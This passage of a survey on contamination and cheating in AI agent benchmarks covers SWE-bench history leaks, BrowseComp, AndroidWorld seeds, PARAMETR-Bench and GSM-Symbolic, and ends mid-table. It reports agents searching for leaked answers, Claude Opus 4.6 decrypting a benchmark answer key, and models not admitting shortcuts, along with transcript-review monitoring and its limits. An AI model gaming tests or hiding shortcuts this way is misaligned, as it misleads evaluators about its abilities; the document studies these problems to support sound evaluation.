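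Two other studies removed only the later history and still found large effects. In *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), none of eight models scored higher on SWE-bench Multilingual after the clean-up, and Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 fell from 57.45% to 50.58% on SWE-bench Pro, a drop of nearly 7 points. Jain found a drop of under 1 point for the same model on the same benchmark, even with web access blocked as well. Opus 4.6 opened the change containing the fix in only 4.67% of the tasks, so either it also learned from the history in other ways or chance explains part of the larger drop. Rates measured with one prompt and set of tools do not reliably predict rates measured with another.

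AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that every model attempted some forbidden shortcut, and that searching the internet for solutions was a common one. The rate did not rise consistently with capability, so the higher rates in Jain's study do not mean that models look up answers more as they become more capable. AISI thinks the rate depends heavily on how the developer trained the model.

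### BrowseComp

Evaluators cannot switch off the web for some benchmarks. BrowseComp, for example, has 1,266 questions that test whether an agent can track down information by browsing. Han and colleagues recommended it over tests like HLE for search agents because its questions call for a search. However, its answers can leak online like those of any other published benchmark.

Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp both as a single agent and with a coordinating agent that divided each question among several subagents, which searched the web and reported back. In March 2026, Anthropic checked both results with an improved detector and corrected the scores in the model's system card.

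In the multi-agent run, Anthropic found 11 questions (0.87%) that the system had answered using leaked benchmark material. It blocked the pages responsible and reran the questions. The system still got eight right, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it to 85.94%. The rerun better shows what the system can do without the leak, though luck also affects the result because each question got only one new attempt.

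In the best single-agent run, the new detector found three cases (0.24%) that the old one had missed. Anthropic marked these wrong without a rerun, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. The multi-agent rate is almost four times as high, possibly because several subagents open more pages than one agent does. The evidence for that is weak, since the same check on Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 11 cases in the multi-agent run and 9 new ones in the single-agent run.

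In two runs, Opus 4.6 also worked out which benchmark it was taking and obtained the answers. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) records the incident.

### Countermeasures and their cost to realism

Evaluators can block the sites that host the answers, as Anthropic did when it tested Opus 4.6 on HLE with web search. Anthropic also had another Claude model read every transcript, and staff checked the ones it flagged. Anthropic marked the confirmed cases wrong. An improved detector later found three more cases, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

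A blocklist covers only the sites someone thought to include. Allowing only approved sources is stricter, but those sources may also contain the answers. Wang and colleagues tested Valyu Deep Research, an agent that seems to draw on selected sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers. On 100 MedQA questions, it never opened a page containing the answer, but it did so 78% of the time on PubMedQA, whose questions come from papers in PubMed.

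CAISI says in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that it is moving its coding tests fully offline. Its cybersecurity tests will still let agents install packages and visit approved sites, because agents had used the internet legitimately in those tests, for example to read software documentation or look up the factors of large numbers. A person doing the same work would also use these sources, so a test without them could underestimate what an agent can do.

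Defences against leaks can also hinder legitimate work in coding tests. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes a ban on fetching web pages, even though some bug reports link to images or discussions that the agent then cannot see. Its evaluators considered a leak the greater risk. They also banned two common commands for reading a project's history, and failed any otherwise successful run that used them. The second rule is easy to enforce, but it penalises an agent that looks through old changes to find when a bug first appeared, as a good programmer might.

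Deleting only the later part of the history sacrifices much less realism, because the agent keeps everything a programmer fixing a new bug would have. Jain's method of removing the whole history and restoring it for grading is safer but also takes away the useful past. Neither method removes every clue. In one task, an agent tried to reproduce a bug in jq, a data-processing program, using the copy already installed on the machine. The bug did not appear because that copy already included the fix. The agent concluded that someone had solved the problem and went looking for the solution. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* similarly reports that Poolside, another model developer, found further shortcuts after removing the history from its test environments.

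Evaluators can review transcripts for copied answers after a test, without restricting the agent's tools. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read them all. It used several AI reviewers, gave them the intended solutions and examples of what to look for, and had people check the results. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them. It acknowledges that checking takes time and may become less effective as models find shortcuts that are harder to spot.

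Asking the agent whether it attempted a shortcut is not a reliable substitute. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to an attempt, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. Outside evaluators of commercial research agents have even less evidence because, as Wang and colleagues note, these products typically return a summary and a list of web addresses without the intermediate steps.

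Evaluators should also tell the agent what it may look up. CAISI found that its Cybench instructions did not forbid agents from searching for solutions. An agent that searched had arguably broken no rule, but its success was still not evidence of hacking skill. Clear rules make comparisons fairer, because a model that interprets vague rules loosely can outscore an equally skilled one that interprets them strictly. CAISI recommends enforcing the rules by reviewing transcripts, so that an agent gains nothing by ignoring them.

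How much web access a benchmark should allow depends on what the score is for. A programmer who finds an existing fix online should normally use it, and a benchmark of everyday work could reasonably reward an agent for doing the same. A score meant to predict how the agent will handle new bugs should not count such fixes, because a new bug has no existing fix to find. For research agents, Wang and colleagues suggest a closed collection of documents that every agent searches. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out much of what makes the live web difficult, including pages that change or disappear.

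### Fresh instances and encrypted answers

A freshly generated instance has no answer online because the task did not exist before the test. Suppose a template asks the agent to add up the expenses in a spreadsheet, and the evaluator picks a new seed just before the run. The template's code fills the spreadsheet with random amounts and computes the correct total for the grader. The agent may find that code or advice on adding up spreadsheets through a web search, but nobody can have posted the total.

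This protection works only if both the seed and the total are kept from the agent. If the evaluator uses a published seed, anyone with the code can recreate the spreadsheet and work out its total in advance. A new seed does not help if the environment contains a file with the result, as happened with the Cybench configuration file.

Encryption protects a fixed set of answers only from those who lack the key. Publishing an encrypted archive with its password keeps the answers from crawlers, but an agent that can browse and run programs may be able to open it. Han and colleagues warned in 2025 that more capable agents might get past simple encryption and access controls. To seal the answers, the benchmark's maintainers have to withhold the key, and other researchers then depend on the maintainers to grade their agents.

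## AndroidWorld and tasks generated from templates

AndroidWorld tests agents on everyday phone tasks, such as adding a calendar event or deleting a file. Its 116 templates cover 20 Android apps and can produce millions of task instances, so each run can use new ones (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024). This prevents agents from relying on memorised answers, but they can still use memorised procedures, and anyone can use the generator to make practice tasks.

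### From a template to a checked result

The agent works on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone. Every task starts with the same phone model, the same versions of Android and the apps, and a clock set to 15 October 2023.

One template reads "Send a text message using Simple SMS Messenger to {number} with message: {message}". For each instance, the generator uses the seed to draw a phone number and a message. Set-up code empties the phone's message database so no earlier message can count as a success. The agent receives the completed instruction, a screenshot and a list of the elements on the screen. It taps, swipes and types until it declares the task finished or reaches the step limit. The checker then searches the database for a text with the same number and message, and clean-up code empties the database for the next task.

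In many templates, the seed also affects what is on the phone at the start. If the task is to delete a file, the setup code creates that file along with others that the agent should leave alone. If the task is to list the events on a certain date, the code adds random events on other dates, so that they cannot change the correct answer.

Because the checker inspects the phone's stored data, the agent can complete the task in any way that produces the right result. For a few tasks with no useful stored data, such as setting a timer without starting it, the checker inspects the screen instead. Writing these checkers takes much more work than drawing random values, because each checker has to work correctly for every value the generator might pick.

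The number of instances says little about how varied the test is. Consider the template "Add a contact named {name} with number {number}", which closely resembles one in AndroidWorld. With 1,000 names and ten million phone numbers, it gives ten billion instances:

1,000 × 10,000,000 = 10,000,000,000

An agent can solve all ten billion tasks generated from the template for adding a contact by opening the contacts app, tapping the button for a new contact, typing the name and number, and saving. Since only the typed text changes, an agent that has learned this procedure has in effect learned every one of these tasks. The number of templates is therefore a better guide to the breadth of the test than the number of tasks.

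Some templates, such as "Take one photo" and "Run the stopwatch", have no blanks, so a new seed gives the agent the same task again. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Generalization in Online Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Agents* that 38 of the 116 templates, about a third, could not produce distinct instances from different seeds.

### What changing the seed does to a score

In 2024, the best agent that Rawles and colleagues tested on AndroidWorld, M3A running on GPT-4 Turbo, scored 30.6%. They then ran it with three seeds and got 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2%.

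Chance alone could produce a spread of this size. If an agent had a 29% chance of solving each of 116 tasks, its score on a run would typically fall about 4 points above or below 29%. Two equally good agents, each run once, would typically differ by about 6 points. A 6-point lead from one run each is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better.

To test how much the seed mattered, the researchers ran M3A 20 times on each of five templates, comparing repeats of one fixed seed with runs on different seeds. The agent failed at adding an expense and at editing a note with the fixed seed, but solved both kinds of task fairly often with different seeds. Both differences were statistically significant.

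This was because some instances were harder than others. To add an expense, the agent has to pick a category. "Housing" is visible at once, but "Food" appears only after scrolling sideways, which the agent never worked out how to do. In the note template, the seed determines whether the agent has to add text at the top, add it at the bottom or replace the whole note, which takes more steps. Repeating one seed shows how reliably an agent solves that instance, but it can be badly misleading about how well the agent handles the template.

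Rawles and colleagues recommend averaging scores over several seeds, but their main results use only seed 30, to match the usual practice in the field. An evaluator who always uses a published seed is running a fixed set of 116 tasks, which can leak like any other fixed test.

### Scores in 2026

Agents have improved greatly since then. *Coati* (November 2026) reported that its agent of the same name averaged 86.5% over three trials, which ranged from 82.8% to 89.7%. *HyMobileAgent* (July 2026) reported 82.6% for its own agent and listed Gemini 3.1 at 80.2%, GPT-5.4-Pro at 70.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 56.0%. The best agents now exceed the 80% that people scored in the original study, although that figure comes from two software engineers who had one attempt at each task.

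Scores from different papers are hard to compare. The developers of the FinalRun agent published a score of 97.4%, but reruns scored 71.6% in *AndroidFlux* (2026) and 59.9% in *Coati*. The reruns may have used different models or settings. Scores also depend on how an agent controls the phone. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 71.8% in *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), where it used a command line instead of the touchscreen, almost 16 points above its score in the *HyMobileAgent* list.

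AndroidWorld may be close to saturation, because flaws in the benchmark cause some of the remaining failures. *MAPLE* (2026) identifies 13 tasks whose design or checker causes problems, for example by rejecting a valid way of doing the task. An agent that failed all 13 could score at most 88.8%. *Coati*'s agent slightly exceeded that in its best trial, so agents can sometimes pass at least one of the 13.

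### Varying more than the parameters

The most detailed criticism of AndroidWorld's design comes from *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026), in which a team at Meta assessed ten benchmarks of agents that operate software through its screens. The team gave AndroidWorld full marks for using real apps, checking the phone's internal data and running in a self-contained environment that evaluators can reset exactly. They gave it only partial marks for the variety of its tasks and for checking that the generated tasks make sense.

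They also complain that AndroidWorld varies only the task instance. A new seed changes the names, dates and files, but not the app's colours, its layout or the screen on which the agent starts. AndroidWorld does vary some of the other data on the phone, such as the extra files and calendar events. However, the same random draw generates both that data and the task, so an evaluator cannot change the data while keeping the request fixed.

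WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks, has the same limitation. It runs on ServiceNow, a platform that large companies use to manage internal requests. According to Rawles and colleagues, it has 29 templates with an average of 622 instances each, or about 18,000 in all. D'Oro and colleagues note that these instances differ in details such as the form to fill in or the question to answer, while the interface and surrounding data stay the same. WorkArena also uses live copies of ServiceNow that, unlike AndroidWorld's emulator, evaluators cannot reset to an identical state, so a rerun of the same instance may start from different conditions.

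The other complaint is that AndroidWorld has no systematic check that every generated task is possible. A payment template, for example, might ask for a transfer of $200 from an account that holds $50. A task can also be complete before the agent starts. AndroidWorld's set-up code prevents many such errors, and six volunteers helped to find and fix more than 30 bugs during development, but nobody can inspect millions of instances by hand. *MAPLE* reports that some AndroidWorld tasks fail because of badly chosen parameters.

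To show what can go wrong when tasks don't vary, D'Oro and colleagues built an agent that never looks at the screen. It replays the taps and keystrokes recorded from a leading model's successful attempts at the same tasks. The script was about one megabyte. They tested it on OSWorld (a set of desktop tasks), 96 tasks from the phone benchmark MobileWorld, and their own benchmark, DigiWorld.

| Benchmark | Leading model | Blind replay of its successes |
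|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (fixed tasks) | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld (fixed tasks) | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld (varied tasks) | 45.7% | 6.9% |

The replay script can outscore the model it copies because it needs only one success per task. A model that solves a task 30% of the time has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of solving it at least once in five attempts. If the task always starts in the same state and responds in the same way, replaying the recorded success will work every time. D'Oro and colleagues prove that the script's expected score equals the share of tasks the model solves at least once in k attempts, which researchers call pass@k. With enough attempts, a developer could therefore bring the script's score close to 100% on any such benchmark, provided the model has some chance of solving every task.

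The team did not try this on AndroidWorld. A plain replay should fail on most templates with blanks, since it would type the old name or phone number. It might still pass many of the 38 templates that never change. A slightly better script could copy the new name and number from the instruction into the recorded steps, and on the contacts template it would probably succeed without using the screen's contents.

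As a remedy, the team proposes DigiWorld, which has 15 purpose-built Android apps, including banking, email and food-ordering apps, and 387 task templates with about 4,300 instances. For each app, an evaluator can independently choose among roughly ten sets of stored data, ten visual themes and ten starting states. The same task of sending $50 might therefore begin on the home screen of a nearly empty account or in the settings of a busy one, in light or dark colours.

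Before any test, automated checks discard combinations that cannot work. One check compares the transfer amount with the account balance. Another runs the grader on the starting state and rejects the combination if the task already counts as complete. More than 3.2 million combinations remain. The blind replay succeeded only on simple navigation tasks, such as logging out, where the right button stays in the same place.

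The study also tested the extra variation on an agent that does look at the screen, Claude Opus 4.6. Its success rate on a task moved up or down by an average of 16 points when only the theme changed, and by 19 points when only the task's parameters changed. Much of this movement is probably chance, because a success rate based on a few attempts varies even when the change makes no real difference. According to an estimate in the study's appendix, the true spread between versions of the same task is only about 5 points, compared with about 25 points between different tasks in the same app. The extra axes therefore seem more useful for defeating replay than for revealing new weaknesses.

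Because tasks differ so much, error margins that ignore those differences are too narrow. In simulations based on DigiWorld results, margins that accounted only for the randomness of repeated attempts contained the true score 17% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. Accounting for differences between versions of a task raised this to 56%, and also accounting for differences between templates raised it to 95%. An evaluator who ran the same AndroidWorld tasks many times but ignored the differences between templates would also get margins that were too narrow.

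DigiWorld also has weaknesses. Its apps are imitations written for the benchmark, whereas AndroidWorld uses real ones. The team that built DigiWorld also wrote the criteria on which it alone gets full marks. Its tasks vary too much for a recorded script to pass them, but the 387 templates do not change, so a developer with access to the generator could train an agent on them.

### Training on the generator

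Developers have openly trained models on tasks from AndroidWorld's generator. Rawles and colleagues had suggested this use, because a program that produces endless tasks and grades them automatically is well suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a training program rewards its successes.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MobileRL*, drew 2,000 practice tasks from the generator. To keep the test separate, they removed only tasks that matched a test task in both content and starting state. A model could therefore practise adding one contact and then be tested on the same template with another name. During this stage, their nine-billion-parameter model rose from 66.2% to 80.2% on AndroidWorld. *HyMobileAgent* later listed the same score for Gemini 3.1, a much more general model.

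Some of that gain carried over to another benchmark. After practising only on AndroidWorld in this stage, the same model rose from 45.0% to 53.6% on AndroidLab, a separate set of 138 phone tasks. This 8.6-point gain was smaller than the 14.0-point gain on AndroidWorld.

Other developers have separated training from testing in different ways. *Succeed or Learn Slowly* (2025) uses the same 80 AndroidWorld tasks for both. *K^2-Agent* (2026) argues that random parameters in each episode "prevent solution memorization". They do prevent an agent from succeeding by memorizing a fixed sequence of taps with fixed text, but not by memorizing a procedure that works for any text.

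*MobileForge* (2026) is clearer about what its score means. Its developers generated 3,249 candidate practice tasks by having an agent explore AndroidWorld's 20 apps, and they described their AndroidWorld score as "in-domain". For an outside test they used MobileWorld, from which they had taken no tasks.

*OpenMobile-2* (2026) checks its training instructions for overlap with several benchmarks by scoring how close two instructions are in meaning, with 1 the closest. Against AndroidWorld, 1.11% of the training instructions scored above 0.7 and none scored above 0.9. This makes copied instructions unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against copied procedures, since two differently worded requests can require almost the same taps.

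Gu and colleagues measured how well training on generated tasks carries over to new ones. They trained the same seven-billion-parameter model in three setups, each holding back a different part of AndroidWorld for testing, and balanced the difficulty of the training and test tasks. The three tests match the degrees of newness described earlier, from new parameter values to new applications.

| New in the test | Templates practised | Templates tested | Gain in points |
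|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter values | 78 | The same 78 | 21.8 |
| Templates | 57, in 14 apps | 18 others, in the same apps | 15.7 |
| Apps | 62, in 12 apps | 16 others, in 5 new apps | 8.3 |

If these gains are comparable, about 70% of the benefit of practice carried over to new templates in familiar apps, but less than 40% carried over to new apps. The model learned some general skills. For example, it became able to delete a recipe after practising a different template that required finding one by name. However, its scores on new templates and new apps soon stopped rising, while those on the practised tasks continued to improve.

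The last two tests had only 54 and 48 instances, so chance could shift either gain by several points. A second training method gave gains of 17.1 points on familiar templates, 15.7 on new templates and 8.3 in new apps. Both methods helped less in new apps, but the second helped almost as much on new templates as on familiar ones. The results are therefore stronger evidence that agents learn particular apps than that they learn particular templates.

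A little practice in the app being tested also raised scores considerably. Gu and colleagues took the model trained on 12 apps and gave it eight practice instances from each of the five new ones. Training a separate copy for each app raised the average score by another 10.4 points. A developer can therefore gain an advantage on a benchmark with a fixed set of apps without training on thousands of generated tasks.

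Like STeP's built-in procedures for WebArena, such training makes sense if the agent only has to work in these 20 apps. The score is misleading as a measure of general skill with phones, or as a comparison between an agent that has practised and one that has not. A new seed can help to reveal memorised instances, but it does not correct for practice, because an agent that has practised a template should do just as well on new instances of it.

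Keeping the goal and changing the app can test whether an agent's skill is general. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) pairs 100 templates with 52 apps, 11 of them from AndroidWorld. An agent might have to set an alarm for 6 p.m. in several clock apps with different menus. On the 48 templates based on AndroidWorld tasks, the average success rate of 13 agents fell from 46.0% in the original apps to 32.7% in the new ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell by 29.0 points.

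Practice on AndroidWorld's own templates does not easily explain this drop. If it did, the agents should have lost less on the 52 templates that the researchers wrote themselves, but their scores there fell by almost the same amount, from 45.2% to 31.4%. The agents may have been more familiar with the original apps, or the new apps may be harder to use. The researchers chose the new apps for their different interfaces and confirmed that a person could complete every task, but the tasks may still be harder in the new apps.

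## PARAMETR-Bench, TeamBench and the comparison of public with withheld seeds

Seeds can help detect contamination as well as produce fresh tasks. A model that does clearly better on published seeds than on withheld ones was probably trained on the published instances. PARAMETR-Bench, a small set of scientific tasks released in 2026, is designed around this comparison. It has too few instances to detect a moderate leak, and even a much larger version would not detect that a model had learned the templates.

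### Rebuilding a task from its seed

A program's "random" choices usually come from a fixed calculation that starts from the seed, so a generator that uses the resulting numbers in the same order always builds the same task from the same seed. A generator has seed stability if anyone can rebuild a task exactly from its seed, its difficulty setting and the version of the code.

The code version matters because a small edit can change every task. Suppose a generator draws the distances of ten galaxies and then the noise in each measurement. If a later version draws the noise first, seed 10 will produce different galaxies. The difficulty setting matters because it controls the amount of data and noise in each task. PARAMETR-Bench's developer proposes publishing the code version and difficulty setting with every score, along with the seeds, the version of the model tested and the name of the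 model that graded the answers.

A new seed may happen to produce a harder task, as with the expense categories in AndroidWorld, but two large sets of tasks from the same generator should be about equally hard. This is an advantage over an ordinary holdout set, whose tasks may be harder or easier than the public ones for reasons unrelated to contamination. Withheld seeds are also easier to replace, because an evaluator who suspects a leak can draw new seeds instead of writing new tasks.

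### Four physics tasks and a deliberate leak

PARAMETR-Bench's developer is a particle physicist who also writes physics problems for AI models. Two of the benchmark's four tasks involve Cepheids, stars whose brightness varies with a regular period. In one, the agent works out how a Cepheid's period relates to its true brightness. In the other, it uses Cepheids and the spectra of invented galaxies to estimate the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe expands. In the third task, the agent finds the mass of an unknown particle from the simulated tracks of the electron and positron it decays into. In the fourth, the agent finds the frequency of a power supply from Lissajous figures, the looping curves that two oscillating signals trace together.

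An agent might guess some of these answers from general knowledge, such as the measured value of the Hubble constant. The generator therefore draws a different value for each instance, from a range centred away from the real value. It also varies the mass of the unknown particle, so naming a famous particle does not help.

The agent works without network access and has ten turns in which to read files, view images and run Python programs. The grader checks the intermediate steps as well as the final answer, using a long list of criteria. Writing these by hand for every instance would be impractical, so the criteria are templates too. One criterion is that the model found that galaxy ___ has redshift ___ (a measure of how far the galaxy's light has stretched). The program that generates the data also fills in the galaxy's name, the correct value and the acceptable range. For one galaxy, the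 correct redshift is 0.02978 and the acceptable range is 0.02928 to 0.03028. A language model marks each criterion as passed or failed. This keeps the criteria consistent with the data, but a mistake in the generator would carry over into the grading of every instance.

The first results date from the end of May 2026 and cover four models at the hardest setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, followed by GPT-5.4 Mini and then DeepSeek V4 Pro. The developer put the best models at roughly 50–70%. In an earlier pilot with a single seed, Gemini scored 74% with ten turns and 65% with fifteen, while Claude scored 42% both times. Extra turns are unlikely to have made Gemini worse, so the 9-point drop probably shows how much scores vary by chance.

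Each model took the tasks with public seeds 10 to 13 and with four private seeds. The developer then put the data for the public seeds, including the correct answers, on Hugging Face to maximise the chance that crawlers would collect it. Publishing the generator alone would have been less effective, since crawlers collect files but rarely run programs. The four models were trained before this release, so their scores can serve as a baseline. The published results include no later model. The developer plans to return to the experiment after about a year, when companies should have trained new models on more recent web data.

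Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers, including those for the private set, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite regraded them as a check. Both are closed models, so the companies hosting them received the private criteria with the correct answers filled in. There is no evidence that anyone trained on this material. If a company did, its next model could do well on both the public and private sets, and comparing the two scores would not reveal the leak. The benchmark's developer could avoid this by drawing new private seeds just before testing that model, but would then have to run the older models on the new instances to get a baseline.

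### How large the gap has to be

Four tasks with four seeds each give 16 instances per set. Suppose that a model's scores on individual instances have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is plausible if it nearly completes some analyses and goes wrong early in others. The average of 16 such scores has a standard error of 25 / √16, or about 6 points. The gap between the two averages is more uncertain, because chance affects both:

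25 × √(1/16 + 1/16) ≈ 8.8 points

A gap is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means more than about 17 points. A model that scored 60% on the private seeds would have to score about 77% on the public ones for the difference to count as evidence of a leak.

For a gap of 5 points to be significant, each set needs n instances, where

1.96 × 25 × √(2/n) = 5

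This gives n = 2 × (1.96 × 25 / 5)² ≈ 190, or about 48 seeds for each of the four tasks. Even then, a leak that truly raised scores by 5 points would go undetected about half the time, because the measured gap is as likely to fall below 5 points as above it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the leak, each set would need about 390 instances.

Comparing public and private scores within each task would reduce these numbers. Both sets contain all four tasks, and the comparison removes the part of the spread in scores that arises because some tasks are harder than others. If the remaining standard deviation were 15 points, a gap of about 10 points would be significant with 16 instances, and a 5-point gap would need about 70. If the private seeds happen to be harder, models trained before the release should also do worse on them, and an evaluator can subtract the older models' gap from the new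 model's.

Some of the noise comes from the agents themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened images 48 times in one Lissajous instance and far fewer in two almost identical ones. Running each instance several times would average out this variation, but not differences in difficulty between seeds. The developer, who works independently, used few seeds to keep the cost of the tests manageable.

### Why 1,900 criteria are not 1,900 observations

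Each set produced about 1,900 pass-or-fail verdicts per model. If the verdicts were independent and the model passed 60% of them, a gap of only about 3 points between the sets would be statistically significant.

The verdicts are not independent, because the roughly 119 criteria for an instance all concern one attempt at one set of data. An agent that misreads the scale of a chart may get every redshift wrong, and then the distances and the Hubble constant as well. Dozens of failed criteria may therefore record a single mistake. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of observations:

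effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the total number of criteria, m is the number per instance, and ρ is the correlation between two criteria from the same instance. The correlation is 0 if the criteria are independent and 1 if they always pass or fail together. A standard deviation of 25 points and a pass rate of 60% imply a correlation of about 0.25. The 1,900 criteria then carry about as much information as 62 independent ones:

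1,900 / (1 + 118 × 0.25) ≈ 62

An evaluator who treated the criteria as independent would declare a leak on a gap less than a fifth of the size really needed.

### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

The best-known comparison of this kind comes from school mathematics. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, took 100 questions from the GSM8K arithmetic test and turned them into templates by replacing the names and numbers with blanks. They added conditions to keep the questions sensible, such as requiring whole-number answers, and generated 50 variants of each question, or 5,000 in all. They then tested 25 models. For 21 of them, the score on the original questions was at the high end of the scores on the variants, and the researchers suggested contamination as one explanation. The size of the drop differed greatly between models:

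| Model | 100 original questions | Average on variants | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 42.0% | 30.5% | 11.5 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 7.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 88.0% | 82.1% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 0.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | −1.5 |

Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers, as one would expect if models had memorised answers, since new names don't change the answer but new numbers usually do. But new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder.

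Critics first objected to the statistics. Mirzadeh and colleagues had compared the scores on the variants with the score on the originals as if the original score were exact. But it was based on 100 questions, and on that many a model with a true accuracy of 87% would typically score about 3 points above or below that figure. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts, argued for a test that allows for chance in both sets. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledged that their results are not significant under that approach, though they did not think extensive statistical testing would add much to their argument.

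Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the comparison on 20 of the open models. Their analysis gives each template its own level of difficulty, so that 50 variants of one question do not count as 50 independent questions. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change. The variants also contain larger numbers than the originals, so the researchers adjusted for number size, measured as the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question. The change then remained significant in only 4 of the 8 models. Testing 20 models at the 5% level would produce about one significant result by chance.

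Some evidence of memorisation remains, because Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for the results of Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B other than patterns learned from the training data. The 12 models without a significant change may still be contaminated, since 100 original questions are too few to detect a small leak.

Mirzadeh and colleagues reported a more dramatic result when they added an irrelevant remark to each question. In one example, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of them are smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis from the total. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat this with GPT-4o and newer models. The original questions were not available, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones, and GPT-5.5 judged the remark truly irrelevant in only 117 of them. On the full set, the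 drop was almost the same as in the 2024 study, but on the 117 questions the three models lost 0 to 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In many of the other questions, a reader could reasonably have thought the remark mattered.

Larger numbers and ambiguous remarks are unrelated to contamination, but both can make a model look as if it had memorised the original test. PARAMETR-Bench is less exposed to this problem because one generator produced both of its sets with the same settings, whereas people wrote the GSM8K originals and a program wrote the variants. Any difference in difficulty between PARAMETR-Bench's sets should be due to chance, and more seeds would shrink it.

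### Reserved seeds in TeamBench and RLE-Bench

Other benchmarks withhold seeds to protect a public ranking. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests teams of agents in which a planner reads the requirements, an executor edits the files and a verifier approves or rejects the result. The benchmark has 851 templates and 931 instances, so most templates appear only once in the released set. Seeds 0 to 2 are public, and the researchers reserve seeds 5 and above for a hidden leaderboard.

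Reserving those seeds achieves little by itself. Kim and colleagues also released the generators, which produce identical files on any machine, so anyone can build the tasks for seed 5. The leaderboard program provides stronger protection by drawing new seeds whenever someone submits an agent, using a random state that only the leaderboard has. Developers can practise on as many instances as they like but cannot know which ones will be in the test.

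To show how much a new seed changes, the researchers compared the files an agent receives under public and held-out seeds for 50 tasks. In 72% of cases, every file was different. This sounds like an almost complete renewal, but changing a single setting is enough to make a file different. The other figure they report, a mean Jaccard similarity of 0.71, is more informative. Jaccard similarity is the number of items two sets share, divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets together. If two versions of a task had 100 lines each, a similarity of 0.71 would mean that they shared about 83 of them:

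83 / (100 + 100 − 83) ≈ 0.71

Kim and colleagues do not say what they counted, but it must have been smaller than whole files. Versions that differ in every file share no whole files, so counting files would have given an average of at most 0.28. The similarity also varied between tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.23.

Much of this overlap is intentional. The generators change configuration values, field names and the location of bugs, but keep the task's structure so that its difficulty stays about the same. A memorised repair may therefore still work. The researchers concede that seeds "do not eliminate semantic contamination", meaning knowledge of the problem and its solution rather than of exact values. They recommend the hidden seeds for studies that depend on resistance to memorisation, but those seeds use the same templates and so have the same weakness. This weakness is most serious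 for the 650 templates based on real GitHub bug reports, since the original fixes may be public, as they are for SWE-bench.

Kim and colleagues do not compare agents' scores on public and reserved seeds, but their other results suggest that such a comparison would need many tasks. They ran 27 combinations of models on 25 tasks with three seeds. The result changed between pass and fail across seeds for 28.9% of the combination-task pairs. The rankings of the 27 combinations also barely agreed across seeds, with correlations of 0.09 to 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement.

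*RLE-BENCH* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses hidden seeds for a different purpose, to stop agents from tuning their solutions to the exact test scenes. It gives coding agents 51 robotics tasks, such as training a robot to walk or designing a mobile base for a robot arm. The agent develops its solution in a simulator and submits it, and a separate grader runs it with seeds the agent cannot access. These seeds give less protection against training-data contamination, because a later model could learn the tasks themselves. The researchers plan to release the benchmark publicly and warn that this could compromise future results.

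Their results also include large gaps that were not caused by a leak. In one group of tasks, agents trained robot controllers and could measure their progress during development. Where the agents could rehearse the final test's tasks, their success in development predicted the official score to within 5 points. Where the final test added disturbances that the agents had never seen, the official scores were 19 points lower in one simulator and 41 points lower in another. A gap between public and hidden scores is evidence of contamination only if the two sets are alike in everything but exposure.

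### What it means if there is no gap

If a later model showed no gap, PARAMETR-Bench's developer would take that as evidence that the benchmark had withstood direct exposure. But the company that trained the model may have left the published files out of its training data, or the model may have seen them without remembering them. An evaluator can partly check this by giving the model the start of a published data table and asking it to continue. A correct continuation would show exposure, but a failure would not rule it out. With 16 instances per set, a real gap of 10 points could also go unnoticed.

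The most important possibility is that the model has learned the templates. PARAMETR-Bench's task descriptions and generator code are public, so a crawler that finds the data may find them too. Developers can also run the generator to produce practice tasks, as they have done with AndroidWorld's. A model that has practised the four analyses should do equally well with any seed.

Suppose that a model would solve 50% of instances without any exposure, and that practice on the templates would raise this to 80%. Suppose also that it may remember the answers to a quarter of the public instances:

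| What the model has learned | Public seeds | Private seeds | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the benchmark | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| A quarter of the public instances | 62.5% | 50% | 12.5 |
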